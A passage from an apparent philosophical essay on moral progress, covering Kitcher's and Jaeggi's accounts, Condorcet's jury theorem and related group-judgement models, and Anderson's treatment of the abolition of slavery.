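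The paper objects that a pure procedure gives no reason for this review. Kitcher might say that the low-born hold their belief only because their superiors taught it to them. But they might learn the belief's whole history and still keep it after a better discussion. Nor can he say that their upbringing has led them away from the moral truth, since on this view there is no truth apart from what the procedure produces. He must either accept that nobody does wrong by leaving things as they are when nobody complains, or appeal to a standard outside the procedure, which would make the conversation more like a trial than a lottery. The paper recommends the first option, because people almost always learn that something is morally wrong by hearing it from others.

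That is a serious problem for the error-correction argument, because the more thoroughly a hierarchy has taught people to accept it, the less there would be to correct. Kitcher may be able to respond by asking whether the low-born would complain if they were fully informed and others treated them as equals. But this is another form of idealisation, and we would need a reason for choosing those conditions.

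Silence may also hide a complaint that people can't yet put into words. Matthew Congdon's book *Moral Articulation*, the subject of a symposium on the website Syndicate, examines how people developed concepts such as sexual harassment. Before the term existed, many women knew that something was wrong at work but had no shared way to say so. A low-born clerk might likewise feel uneasy whenever a colleague praises him for knowing his place. Kitcher's inquiry could start from this unease, but unease is much easier to overlook than a petition.

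The paper also asks why progress of this kind should matter morally. If the purpose of ethics is to spare us the unpleasantness of living with people of limited sympathy, we have a prudential reason to take part, but most people who try to act rightly are not trying to avoid unpleasantness. The paper ends with the hopeful suggestion that a shared moral practice might create moral facts, in a similar way to how people's acceptance of money makes a banknote worth ten pounds. But if acceptance alone were enough, universal acceptance of rank would make rank right. Acceptance would have to come about in the right way, and we would again need to explain what makes that way right.

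### Learning and unlearning

Rahel Jaeggi, a philosopher in the tradition of critical theory, also thinks that progress needs no fixed goal. In *Précis* (2025), a summary of her book *Progress and Regression*, she contrasts a hiker, who makes progress by getting closer to a summit, with the inventor of the telephone, who was not working toward the smartphone. People solved one technical problem after another, and each solution raised new ones. She thinks societies change in a similar way, and that whether a change counts as progress depends on how it happens. It is progressive if people learn from their problems and crises, and regressive if something blocks this learning. If you woke up one morning able to fly, she says, it would be odd to say you had made progress in flying, because you wouldn't have learned anything.

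She distinguishes two levels of problem. A society has a first-order problem when the rains fail and people go hungry. If droughts come regularly and it still builds no granaries, it has a second-order problem, since something in its institutions or beliefs prevents it from dealing with the first. Progress takes place at this second level, where she asks whether a society has learned to learn. The distinction is useful for the case of the province. A governor who sends soldiers every time there is a riot may solve the first-order problem each time without asking why riots keep happening. If he sets up an office to hear complaints before people riot, he has improved the province's ability to learn.

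Jaeggi avoids a fixed goal partly because Europeans used to treat their own history as the path everyone else had to follow, and justified colonial rule by claiming to help others along it. If progress is a way of changing, different societies can progress along different paths.

Sauer (2025), in *Trust the Process*, objects to Jaeggi that there is nothing wrong with naming improvements directly. When infant mortality falls from 40% to almost nothing, things are better because fewer children die, whatever anyone learned. He suspects that Jaeggi is anxious about judging other societies, but thinks such judgements don't license conquest, just as judging that seven-year-olds read less well than adults doesn't license using force against them. Jaeggi's approach wouldn't avoid the comparison anyway, since some societies will have learned less than others.

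He also argues that learning is neither sufficient nor necessary for progress. Nazi officials at the Wannsee Conference in 1942 used what they had learned to plan the murder of millions of Jews. Banning thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, made things better without, he thinks, unblocking anyone's ability to solve problems. The thalidomide example is weak, because governments responded to the disaster by requiring stricter testing of new drugs, which looks very much like learning to learn. The Wannsee example is harder to answer. Jaeggi counts fascism as regression and says that making a broken practice work again isn't enough for progress. But the planners at Wannsee could have become better at learning from experience in the ordinary sense. To deny that this counts as learning, she has to make concern for their victims part of what the word means.

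The same difficulty arises in ordinary politics. Voters who want to close a border may say experience has taught them that immigration divides a country, while their opponents say those voters have refused to learn. The dispute is partly about facts and partly about what kind of country is worth having, and neither side can settle the second question by claiming that it alone has learned.

Sauer checks a change by asking people who have tried both arrangements which they prefer. He knows of no society that gave up slavery and later wanted it back. Yet France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, and Napoleon's government reimposed it in Guadeloupe in 1802. Sauer could fairly reply that the people it enslaved again had also tried both and did not want slavery back. But that reply shows that his test, like Kitcher's conversation, depends on whose preferences count.

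### A hierarchy that keeps the peace

Suppose the governor wants to end the riots over appointments. He could open the posts to everyone, though the well-born might then start riots of their own. Instead he keeps the posts closed, pays the low-born small pensions, founds schools that teach their children that every rank has its own dignity, and holds a yearly festival in their honour. Two generations later there are no riots, and hardly anyone wants a post that he can't have. If the problem was conflict, the governor has solved it, perhaps more completely than if he had opened the posts.

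Whether this counts as progress depends on what the original problem was, and *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* points out that Kitcher's account is ambiguous about that. If our ancestors wanted to escape the costs of limited sympathy, a peaceful hierarchy is one way to do it. If the problem was that their sympathy was too limited, the governor has not solved it, but then the theory starts from the moral view that people ought to care more about each other. Jaeggi accepts that people recognise something as a problem only in the light of norms they already have. This is plausible, but it means that people who have never expected equality may not notice that they lack it. According to Ebner-Landy, in *Norm Smuggling*, Jaeggi had earlier said that a successful form of life finds "the appropriate solution" to its problem, but the believer in rank may disagree with others about which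 solution is appropriate.

Pragmatists can reply that the governor had no right to decide alone what the problem was or when he had solved it, because the people who bear a problem must have a say. The low-born had complained about being shut out of the posts, and he changed the complainants so that he could leave the posts closed. If they had known what he was doing and been free to refuse, they would probably have refused. This is the best reply to the objection, and it also gives pluralists the argument they want against rulers settling such questions for other people.

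But a believer in rank will ask why the low-born should have a say. One answer is that solutions imposed on people don't last. This is an empirical claim, and the long history of caste and slavery counts against it. Another answer is that the low-born matter as much as anyone. That may well be true, but it is the value in dispute, so the believer in rank can't learn it from a procedure that already assumes it.

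Kitcher treats his conditions as open to revision, unlike Jürgen Habermas, who argues that anyone who takes part in serious discussion already presupposes its basic rules. Kitcher expects people to keep improving the method when adjustments lead to more systematic success, without ever reaching a final version. He arrived at the conditions by studying cases of progress that hardly anyone now doubts, such as abolition, and asking what the reformers did right. Philosophers of science have similarly learned about scientific method by studying good science, but they can point out that the science they study made successful predictions. Someone who took the long peace of a well-ordered empire as a model of progress would arrive at a different method, in which obedience might matter more than inclusion.

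People could not use Kitcher's method to abandon inclusion permanently. Everyone in the province might agree, after a long and sympathetic discussion, to leave all future decisions to a council of the well-born. But for Kitcher, a change is progressive only if people would retain it through an endless series of inclusive conversations, and the council would end those conversations. The province could therefore try out the council, but would have to let the low-born call everyone back to reconsider. This is an advantage of Kitcher's view, because it rules out irrevocable exclusion without declaring any present arrangement perfect. It doesn't help against a council that never included the low-born. Its members could be well informed, fond of each other and willing to revise any decision, and still choose to exclude everyone else at every meeting.

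### What engineers can agree on

Engineers also make progress without knowing what a perfect design would be. Soon after the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940, drivers noticed that its deck rose and fell in the wind. In November, a wind of about 40 miles an hour twisted the deck until it broke apart. Engineers studied models in a wind tunnel and designed a much stiffer replacement, which opened in 1950. They made progress by moving away from a failure, as Kitcher recommends.

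They did, however, agree on what a bridge was for. When people disagree about a project's purpose, engineering looks more like ethics. If a dam supplies a city with water but floods a valley where people used to farm, engineers can test whether the dam is sound, but not whether anyone should have built it. The argument about hereditary rank is mostly a disagreement about purpose.

Resentment is also harder to interpret than a bridge's movement under load, because people can get used to being passed over. Complaints can also increase while things are getting better. Tocqueville thought the French found their burdens harder to bear before the Revolution because some had already been lifted. Similarly, low-born clerks who have just won the minor posts may be angrier than their parents were about the posts still closed to them.

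Engineers can often test a model before they build anything, but social reformers may learn whether a change was a mistake only after they have made it. In the Syndicate symposium, Kristina Gehrman gives the example of same-sex marriage. Some critics think marriage is inherently oppressive and that extending it to more couples was a mistake. They may be proved right or wrong only after many people have built their lives around same-sex marriage, and Gehrman thinks it will then be too late to undo the change.

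Mill's experiments of living offer a divided society a partial remedy, since one province can open its posts to the low-born before its neighbours do. If the low-born welcome the change and the well-born still resent it, Kitcher would want the two groups to judge the result together, as equals. But a visiting official who believes in rank would doubt that they are equals.

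## Mathematical models of groups judging moral questions

Someone who doesn't see others as his equals might still listen to them if shown that a crowd gets things right more often than he does. In 1785 Condorcet proved that this is true under certain conditions. Schwartzberg (2015), in *Epistemic Democracy and its Challenges*, describes epistemic democrats as those who justify democracy by the ability of the many to make correct decisions, and Condorcet's jury theorem is central to their mathematical case. Later models describe how people with different methods search for a solution, how opinions settle in a group, and when someone benefits from reconsidering his own values. All these models make assumptions about what there is to get right, and for moral questions most of the argument is about those assumptions.

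### Condorcet's jury

Condorcet modeled a group voting on a question with two possible answers. He assumed that one answer is correct whatever the voters think, that each voter is more likely than not to choose it, and that the votes are independent, so learning that one voter is right does not change the probability that another is. In the simplest version, every voter has the same probability of choosing correctly, called the voter's competence. Under these assumptions, a larger group is more likely to have a majority for the right answer, and a large enough group is practically certain to have one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the voters to repeated tosses of a coin biased towards the truth.

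If 101 voters each have a competence of 0.55, on average about 55.5 of them vote correctly, with a standard deviation of about 5 (the square root of 101 × 0.55 × 0.45). The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer vote correctly, which is about one standard deviation below the average and happens about 16% of the time. The majority is therefore right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 such voters would be right more than 99.9% of the time. By the same theorem, if each voter's competence is 0.45, a majority of 101 is right about 16% of the time, and adding more voters lowers that chance.

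People who vote in secret and never discuss the question may still make correlated errors, because they may have learned the same prejudices from the same schoolbooks. Suppose every voter has a competence of 0.6 on 70% of questions, but a prejudice they all grew up with lowers it to 0.3 on the other 30%. Their average competence is 0.51, so if their errors were independent, the majority in a large enough electorate would almost never be wrong. Instead, the majority gets nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the questions that touch the prejudice wrong. It is right about 70% of the time, and increasing the electorate from ten thousand to ten million would not improve that.

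Seventy per cent is still much better than the 51% that a single voter manages. Even with only 101 voters, this province is right about 69% of the time, whereas 101 independent voters with a competence of 0.51 are right only 58% of the time. The harm is that the province's mistakes are concentrated on questions that touch the shared prejudice. On such a question, a villager chosen at random would give the visitor the right answer 30% of the time, but a vote among 101 villagers would almost never produce it.

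The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a general tension between the theorem's conditions. To make the votes independent, we have to sort questions by every influence the voters share, and most people will then probably be wrong about some types of question. If we treat all the questions together, people may well be right more often than not, but their errors are no longer independent.

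Suppose that some people in the province grew up elsewhere, without the prejudice, and keep their usual competence of 0.6 on the questions it affects. If fewer than a third of voters share the prejudice, the average competence on those questions is above one half, so the majority in a large electorate will almost certainly be right. A large vote would still almost certainly go the wrong way if half the voters shared the prejudice.

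### What a moral voter has to be good at

In a criminal trial, a juror's competence is the probability that his verdict is correct, which has a clear meaning because the accused either committed the crime or did not. In 1906 the scientist Francis Galton collected the entries from a competition at a cattle fair, where visitors had guessed the weight of an ox after slaughter. The middle guess was within 0.8% of the actual weight, which Galton could know because someone had weighed the carcass. For a moral realist, a voter's competence on a moral question is similarly the probability that his answer is true. But we have no comparable measurement to check moral answers against, so we can't measure anyone's competence without relying on our own moral judgements.

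Nearly everyone can see that it is wrong to cheat a blind customer, but success on easy cases doesn't show that people are reliable on disputed ones. Someone can be right about most moral questions and still be wrong about most of those that touch a prejudice, and the error-correction argument is mainly about such questions. If premise 1 of that argument is true and we hold some seriously mistaken values, then most of us are currently wrong on those matters, and a vote would only confirm the mistake. Besides the jury theorem, a defender therefore needs something, such as discussion or experience, that raises each person's chance of being right on the disputed question above one half. If that chance rose from 0.45 to 0.55, the majority of 101 voters would go from being right 16% of the time to being right 84% of the time, so a small change in either direction would matter a great deal.

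The result of a vote doesn't reveal whether voters are, on average, more likely to be right than wrong. The political theorist Robert Goodin pointed out that if 60% of voters support a proposition and 40% oppose it, the theorem implies that their average competence is either 0.60 or 0.40, and we still have to decide which.

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund rejected Condorcet's assumption about competence and called the theorem "too shaky a basis" for democracy. Voters may have systematic biases, for example about race or sex, that make them less accurate than a coin toss. Their accuracy also depends on how a ballot divides up the possible answers. Suppose there are ten ways of filling the posts and the ballot asks whether the seventh is the best. Most people will probably answer correctly if it is not, but most may miss it if it is, because they had no particular reason to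 single it out. So the same voters can have a better than even chance of being right when the correct answer is no and a worse than even chance when it is yes.

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund argues that part of democracy's value rests on its applying intelligence to what should be done. He acknowledges that people doubt whether political questions have correct answers, and whether the masses would find them. He claims only that democratic procedures tend to do better than chance, and better than any other arrangement that we could justify to the people who have to live under it. He allows that some people may judge better than others, but thinks that we can't identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so those they ruled would have a fair objection. If an official named the well-born as the better judges, for example, the low-born could reply that this is the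 very thing in dispute.

### More than two answers

Estlund also objected that important political decisions seldom involve only two options. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, showed that the theorem extends to more than two options under plurality voting, in which the option with the most votes wins even if it has no majority. They assumed that exactly one option is correct. If voters decide independently and each is more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one, the correct option is the most likely to win, and its chance of winning approaches certainty as the electorate grows.

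Under plurality voting, a large group can be likely to choose the right option even if each voter's chance of choosing it is well below one half. Suppose each voter has a probability of 0.40 of choosing the right option and probabilities of 0.35 and 0.25 of choosing two wrong ones. The right option wins outright 41% of the time with 11 voters, 69% with 101 and 96.5% with 1,001. The improvement is slow if voters barely favour the right option. With probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, it wins outright only 49% of the time even with 1,001 voters. List and Goodin compared plurality voting with rules that use each voter's full ranking of the options, and found that the choice of rule usually made little difference with a fairly large electorate.

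This answers the complaint about two options but does not solve the problem of prejudice. If each voter has a 0.40 chance of choosing a popular mistake and a 0.35 chance of choosing the right option, a large electorate will almost certainly choose the mistake. The right option also has to be on the ballot. A council could vote for generations on three ways of ranking families without anyone proposing that it stop ranking them. A province with dissenters is more likely to hear that proposal, which may help it more than the dissenters' votes do.

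### Voting without a shared standard

List and Goodin added that voting is good at finding the truth only insofar as there are political truths to find. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, likewise say that the main metaphysical assumption behind these theorems is that an objectively correct alternative exists.

The assumption does not require the correct answer to be the kind of fact that realists believe in. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the answer only has to be independent of the vote, the discussion and the size of the group. For example, if the province has already committed itself to a charter, its people can be more or less competent at judging what the charter requires. On Kitcher's view, a voter's competence could be the chance of correctly predicting what people would continue to endorse in ideal conversations. But if the right answer is simply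 whatever today's procedure produces, as in a fair lottery, nobody can be good or bad at finding it.

Condorcet's theorem can't settle which answer is right if people judge the answers by different standards. Suppose that 60% of a large electorate votes to open the posts. The voters' competence is about 0.6 by the standard of the official who came to admire sympathy, and about 0.4 by the standard of his colleague, who honours his ancestors. As more ballots are counted, the first can conclude from the theorem that the majority is almost certainly right, and the colleague can conclude that it is almost certainly wrong. A realist would say that one of these figures is correct and that we don't know which. If values depend on the people who hold them, there may be no fact about which is correct.

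In some versions of the theorem, each person votes on what is best for himself, and the group's standard is what is best for most of its members. Such a vote can be very accurate and still disappoint people who care about justice. If 60 well-born voters would each lose a little from opening the posts and 41 low-born voters would each gain a great deal, an accurate vote keeps the posts closed. Adding up the gains and losses would be a different standard, and voting can't settle the moral question of which standard to use.

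Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, also set the standard for correct moral judgment in advance. In their model, a person with limited time and attention has to choose between taking more beings into account and thinking further ahead about the consequences for fewer of them. Two people with the same values may disagree because they divide their effort differently, and progress means coming closer to what someone with unlimited capacity would decide. The model is useful for explaining mistakes that better reasoning could correct, but it takes as given which beings matter and how to measure how well things go for them. An official who ignores people of low birth is making a mistake in the model only if the modeller has counted them among the beings who matter.

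### Different minds with the same goal

Hélène Landemore made a more ambitious case for democracy in *Democratic Reason* (2013). According to a 2014 review of the book, Equality by Lot's *Epistemic Democracy and Sortition*, she relies on Condorcet's theorem, the law of large numbers and recent results about diversity, and assumes that citizens act in good faith and do better than chance on average. She wants people to deliberate before they vote, and thinks the discussion should include everyone because nobody can tell in advance who will have the useful idea.

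One of her illustrations is the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which a jury is about to convict a boy of murder. A juror who grew up in a slum knows how people hold a switchblade and sees that the wound doesn't fit. Another, who noticed marks on a witness's nose, realises that she normally wears glasses. Each contributes something the others lacked, but every contribution bears on whether the boy did it, and all the jurors agree that this is what matters. When one rants about people from the slums, the others get up and turn their backs on him.

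This part of her case rests on a mathematical result from *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004), by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page. They simulated searchers looking for the highest number on a large circle of random numbers. Each searcher has a short list of step lengths. A searcher with steps of 3, 7 and 10 checks the numbers that many places ahead, moves whenever it finds a higher one, and stops when none of its steps helps. The next searcher then continues from there. Groups picked at random tended to do better than groups of the best individual searchers, because the best searchers had similar lists and got stuck in the same places.

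Hong and Page also proved that a large enough random group beats an equally large group of the best individuals in a much larger population. The theorem assumes, roughly, that no searcher always finds the best solution alone, but that wherever a search gets stuck, somebody in the population can improve on the result.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem proves much less than it appears to. In a very large population, the best individuals are all copies of the single best searcher, so together they do no better than that searcher does alone. The theorem assumes that this searcher sometimes gets stuck, and that a large enough random group contains somebody who can help at every sticking point. The conclusion is hardly more than a restatement of these assumptions. Thompson also thought the simulations showed that randomness, rather than diversity, was useful.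 Daniel Singer later defended the diversity interpretation. Patrick Grim and colleagues found that the result depends on the problem, and that experts can do better when the values on the circle are less random, so that good solutions tend to lie near other good ones. Thompson seems right about the theorem, but the simulations still illustrate how people who are good in the same way can get stuck at the same points.

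A more serious limitation for the error-correction argument is that every searcher on the circle sees the same number at each point. Hong and Page's searchers use different methods but agree completely about which outcomes are better, whereas pluralism as defined here is about people with different values. Two searchers with different values could see different numbers. One might stop at a point marked "posts by examination" because he sees a high number there, while the other sees a low number and walks back to "posts by birth". They could keep reversing each other's moves forever. Page separated the two kinds of diversity in *The Difference* (2007), crediting differences in how people think with better solutions and warning that differences in what they ultimately want can cause trouble.

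People with different values often have different methods and experience, so a mixed province may gain from its diversity when its members want the same thing. For example, the low-born and the well-born both want the canals to work, and a low-born farmer may know why they silt up. The model supports including him in discussions about the canals, but it doesn't support the idea that discussion will find the right answer about rank.

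### Three councillors who average their views

According to the diversity prediction theorem, another result Landemore uses, the squared error of a group's average guess exactly equals the average individual squared error minus the variance of the guesses. For example, three councillors might estimate the share of low-born children who could pass the examination after a few years of schooling at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, when the true figure is 0.8. Their average guess is 0.5, with a squared error of 0.09. The individual squared errors are 0.36, 0.09 and 0, which average 0.15, and the variance of the guesses is 0.06. For a given average individual error, the group's average is therefore more accurate when the guesses vary more. The variance depends only on the guesses, but the errors are defined only if there is a true figure.

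The same three numbers could instead be the councillors' views of what share of the posts *ought* to go to the low-born. Morris DeGroot's 1974 model shows how such views might converge. In each round, every person replaces his opinion with an average of everyone's opinions, weighted by how much he trusts each person. If the councillors trust each other and themselves equally, all three hold 0.5 after one round and stay there. This happens whether the right share is 0.2 or 0.8, and if it is 0.8, the councillor who began with the right answer has given it up.

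With other weights they agree on a different value. If all of them give the first councillor a weight of 0.6 and each of the others 0.2, they settle at 0.38. If he listens only to himself and the others give him any weight, everyone ends up at his 0.2. The final view depends on where people started and whom they trusted. Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson showed that a large group can end up close to the truth, much as the guesses about Galton's ox did, if the starting opinions are independent estimates that are right on average and nobody keeps too much influence. Averaging only combines information that the opinions already contain, so a prejudice that everyone shared at the start will remain at the end.

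To model tracking, suppose that after averaging in each round, every councillor also moves a tenth of the way towards the right answer, perhaps in response to arguments or complaints. If the right share is 0.9, their shared view is 0.54 after one round, 0.76 after ten and 0.85 after twenty. Three others who start at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 also end up near 0.9, whereas by averaging alone they would have stayed at 0.2. Only one councillor needs to respond to the truth, as long as the others listen to him, though the group then moves at about a third of the speed. This models the influence Mill hoped dissenters would have.

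Two signs would suggest that groups are tracking the right answer. Averaging never takes a group outside the range of its first opinions, so if all three end at 0.85 when nobody began above 0.8, something else has moved them. And if groups that began far apart and had no contact arrive at the same view, their starting points can't explain the agreement. Neither sign proves tracking, however. A common fear, or an inherited sympathy of the kind Street described, could produce both signs by pulling every group towards 0.9, even if the right share were 0.3.

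To tell these apart, we would want to know what the group would have concluded if the right answer had been different. Galton could have tested his crowd on another ox. But most realists think that basic moral truths could not have been otherwise, so we can only look for indirect evidence. Hassan asked for evidence that argument moved people more than pressure did. It would also help to know whether the view lasted once any pressure had gone. If the well-born came to favour opening the posts as readily as the low-born, even though they would lose by it, self-interest would be a poor explanation. The same tests apply to the real-world convergence that survey researchers have observed.

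### When it pays to think again

DeGroot and the economist Richard Cyert also treated people who are unsure of their own values as learning about an unknown quantity from experience. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) prove theorems about a different process they call value refinement, in which a person divides an option into more specific versions and asks what he thinks of each.

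Suppose the official gives the option "open some posts to the low-born" a value of 10, without having considered which posts. He thinks there is an even chance that opening the clerkships and opening the magistracies are both worth 10 to him. Otherwise one is worth 14 and the other 6, and he doesn't yet know which. If he chooses without thinking further, he can expect 10. If he first works out how much he values each, he can expect 12, because he will choose the one worth 14 if the values differ. Decision theorists have long known that information about the world can raise expected value in the same way, but here the official learns about his own values.

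London and Mohseni prove that this holds generally under two conditions. The person must think the versions might differ in value, and his present valuation must equal the average of the valuations he expects to have after reflection, a condition they call the refinement reflection principle. Refining his best option then has a positive expected value, because the better of two unequal things is worth more than their average.

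Reflection takes time, so a person reflecting on a moral question also has to decide when to stop. If each further distinction takes the same amount of time and brings a smaller expected gain than the one before, he should continue as long as the next expected gain is at least the value of that time. If the time for each distinction is worth 0.5 and the expected gains are 2, 1.2, 0.7 and 0.3, he should draw three distinctions and stop, for an expected net gain of 2.4.

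The theorem measures the gain by the values a person expects to hold after reflection. The colleague who honours his ancestors can do the same with "keep the posts closed", discover a stricter and more dignified way of doing it, and gain just as much. Caligula could also gain by refining his cruelties. London and Mohseni say they are modelling how a person specifies more precisely the commitments he already endorses, and they set aside experiences that transform what he values. The reflection principle also prevents him from expecting to find that he has overvalued an option, because if he did expect that, he should already value it less. This is reasonable, but it means the theorem leaves out the worry that his values are wrong by some standard he doesn't hold.

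This may not trouble an idealised subjectivist, who thinks that the standard is what a person would value after reflection. He can use the theorem to tell when looking for value errors is worthwhile. A realist must also assume that people who clarify their values bring them closer to the truth, but the theorem does not establish this.

Two people who refine what they want may also find that they can both have it. In London and Mohseni's example, an arborist and a baker quarrel over a rare orange until they realise that he wants the seeds and she wants the rind. The paper's theorems about conflict generalise this example. In a two-person game where one side's gain is the other's loss, refinement by either player raises the expected total payoff of the best equilibrium, the best outcome that neither player would want to depart from alone. The proof assumes that neither player is certain the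 conflict will remain total, and that surprises favouring one player do not, on average, harm the other. In bargaining, both parties expect to gain from refinement if they may turn out to care about different parts of what they are dividing. The gain is largest when their priorities are exactly opposed.

People with different values can benefit from trading with one another, even if there is no moral truth. But the arborist and the baker can both be satisfied with a trade without having corrected any moral mistake. The bargaining theorem also assumes that the parties start in equal positions and would do equally badly if the talks failed, which isn't true of the low-born and the official. The two groups may still find arrangements that suit both sides, perhaps because the well-born care most about ceremonies and the low-born about salaries. But if the well-born value a post partly because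 the low-born can't have it, describing the posts more precisely won't help them share that part of its value.

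## The abolition of slavery as a test case

Slavery became illegal throughout the Americas between 1777, when Vermont's constitution banned it for adults, and 1888, when Brazil freed its last slaves. Hardly anyone now defends it in public. If societies have ever corrected a serious moral mistake, most people would cite abolition as the example. Theorems about fair bargaining can't explain how slavery ended, because no Caribbean planter bargained as an equal with the people he owned.

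In *The Social Epistemology of Morality* (2013), Elizabeth Anderson asked how we can know that abolition was moral learning without assuming that our present beliefs are right. If we call abolition a correction simply because slavery is wrong, a slaveholder could use the same method to call the return of slavery a correction. Anderson instead looks at how the change came about, an approach she later summarised in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023). If people changed their norms through learning or discovery, we have reason to think the new norms are better. She names two ways of learning, reducing bias and what Mill called experiments in living.

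### Why argument did so little

Anderson thinks right and wrong depend on which principles everyone could accept for living together. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics podcast *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she says philosophers can't work these principles out alone, because what other people can accept is partly an empirical question. She also distrusts their habit of testing principles on imaginary cases. People often regret even carefully considered decisions once they have lived with them, so she expects even less from deliberation about situations nobody will ever face.

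She thinks power over others makes people's moral judgement worse still. Tam sets out this part of her argument in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*. People who can enforce their demands without answering to anyone find it very hard to tell what they want from what is right, and they bend the facts or the principles to suit themselves, often without realising it.

One of Anderson's examples is Condorcet, who proved the jury theorem and wrote against slavery. He thought that slavery violated universal rights, but he wanted to end it over several decades. He imagined that if slaves became free at once, they would form mobs and take revenge, and the plantations would collapse. He also imagined that their masters, whose rapes and murders he knew about, could meanwhile teach them to use freedom responsibly. Yet he demanded equal rights for women without delay. Anderson takes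 the difference as a sign of bias. This is good evidence because it relies on a principle Condorcet accepted. It isn't conclusive, since he may sincerely have thought that freeing slaves was more dangerous than letting women vote.

Committed defenders of slavery had answers to the usual moral arguments, as Anderson describes in "Moral Bias and Corrective Practices" (2015). When abolitionists quoted the golden rule, a slaveholder could say that he treated his slaves as he would want to be treated if he were a slave. Both sides also cited the Bible, and many white abolitionists shared their opponents' belief in white superiority. Reflective equilibrium therefore didn't clearly favour the abolitionists.

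In *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), Anderson describes how William Henry Brisbane, a South Carolina slaveholder, set out to refute an argument against slavery by the clergyman Francis Wayland, found that he couldn't, and went on justifying slavery anyway. Brisbane eventually freed his slaves, after buying back some he had sold, so the argument may have slowly persuaded him, but few other slaveholders did the same.

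Anderson thinks the powerful start to listen only when they can no longer carry on as usual. She uses "contention" for the ways people without power bring this about, including petitions, strikes, escapes and rebellions. Slaves in the French Caribbean and the American South ran away, broke tools and defended themselves against violent masters. According to Tam, Anderson argues that this resistance made the masters' abuses harder to ignore, and that the authorities responded with concessions such as free Saturday afternoons and a right to complain formally.

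Contention can also provide evidence. Defenders of slavery wrote at length that slaves were happier than wage workers in the North. Anderson replies that slaves kept escaping to the North, while free workers did not go south and ask to become slaves. This refutes the factual claim about which life people preferred, about as clearly as social evidence can. To conclude that slavery was wrong, Anderson relies on her view that for a rule to be wrong is for it to be unacceptable to some of the people who have to live under it, which makes every escape evidence against slavery itself.

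But the defenders of slavery contended too. In 1860 and 1861 eleven Southern states seceded, and hundreds of thousands of white Southerners went to war, in effect, because they refused to live under a government that might end slavery. If mass refusal is evidence that people can't all accept an arrangement, their refusal was evidence against abolition as well. Anderson can reply that the slaves refused to be owned, whereas the Confederates refused to stop owning them, and that power had biased the Confederates. That seems right. But it requires weighing refusals by what people are demanding, and a slaveholder who thought that black people's refusals didn't count would reject that method.

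### Three trials of free labour

Emancipation also let people observe the results of ending slavery. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson studied Haiti, Jamaica and the United States as experiments in living. She argues that such experiments are more likely to correct bias when everyone affected can help design them and interpret the results. In all three places, people disagreed about what the experiment was testing.

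Haiti was the French colony of Saint-Domingue when its slaves rebelled in 1791. Two years later a French commissioner, who needed soldiers against Britain and Spain, declared the slaves in the north free, and in 1794 the revolutionary government in Paris abolished slavery in all French colonies. Toussaint Louverture, a former slave, soon controlled Saint-Domingue. According to *Freedom and bondage in revolutionary Haiti*, he was anxious to restore trade, but it was unclear whether he could rebuild the economy with free labour. He sent most of the freed people back to the plantations to work under military discipline in return for a quarter of the crop. Many of them wanted their own farms, and in 1801 some rebelled against him. Later rulers also tried to revive the plantations, but by the 1820s Haiti exported almost no sugar.

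Slavery's defenders abroad treated this as proof that black people would not work without a whip. They also cited the 1804 massacre of most of the remaining French colonists, which might seem to confirm Condorcet's fear of revenge. But the massacre followed a French invasion and an attempt to restore slavery, and more than ten years of war had damaged Haiti's economy. If Haiti clearly tested anything, it was whether freed people would accept plantation discipline, even from a leader who had been a slave, and many would not.

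In Jamaica the British government ran something closer to a planned trial. An 1833 act made slaves "apprentices" from 1834. Field workers still owed their former masters up to 45 hours of unpaid labour a week, which the government expected would teach them to work for wages. Griffith-Hughes (2003) argues that the planters could have won the workers' cooperation by improving conditions, but instead drove them off the estates through coercion. The government, which had lost its North American colonies, was reluctant to overrule local legislatures. Apprenticeship ended in 1838, two years early. Many planters then charged high rents for the cottages and gardens the workers had long used, so many families left to farm small plots elsewhere, and sugar production fell sharply.

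White observers, including abolitionists, took the fall in output and the freed people's refusal to work long hours as signs that the freed people weren't ready for freedom. According to Tam, Anderson thinks the observers misinterpreted this evidence. People who had been worked to exhaustion had good reason to grow their own food, recover from injuries and spend time with their families. Many of the same observers admired a man who was his own boss, which is what the freed people were trying to be, so this criticism also relies on the observers' own standard.

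The American trial began in late 1861, during the Civil War, when the Union navy captured the area around Port Royal, South Carolina. The planters fled, leaving thousands of slaves behind. Northern reformers came to show that free workers could grow cotton better than slaves had. The freed people often wanted to plant corn and potatoes first, and they argued with their new employers over pay. Some managed to buy land, but in most of the South the old owners kept theirs or got it back. Freed people there refused to work in gangs under an overseer, as they had under slavery. Many became sharecroppers, farming a family plot for part of the crop, and high interest charges kept a lot of them in debt.

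Anderson concludes that in all three places the freed people ended up freer than many white abolitionists' arguments would have made them, because they took part in deciding what free labour meant. This is easy to believe if the comparison is with Condorcet's proposal, which would have continued slavery for decades. The result is less impressive compared with what the freed people asked for, which was mostly land.

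The three trials refuted several predictions. Freed people did work, and in Jamaica emancipation passed without the massacre that planters had warned of. But the export figures measured sugar sales, which were what most people who published verdicts on the experiments cared about. A freed family in the hills that ate well and sold a few vegetables at market would have counted the same years as a success. The freed people changed the meaning of freedom, at least among those who paid attention to them. Many white abolitionists had thought of a free worker as someone who could sell his labour to a planter, but the freed people wanted to live without a master at all.

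### Why Britain acted in the 1780s

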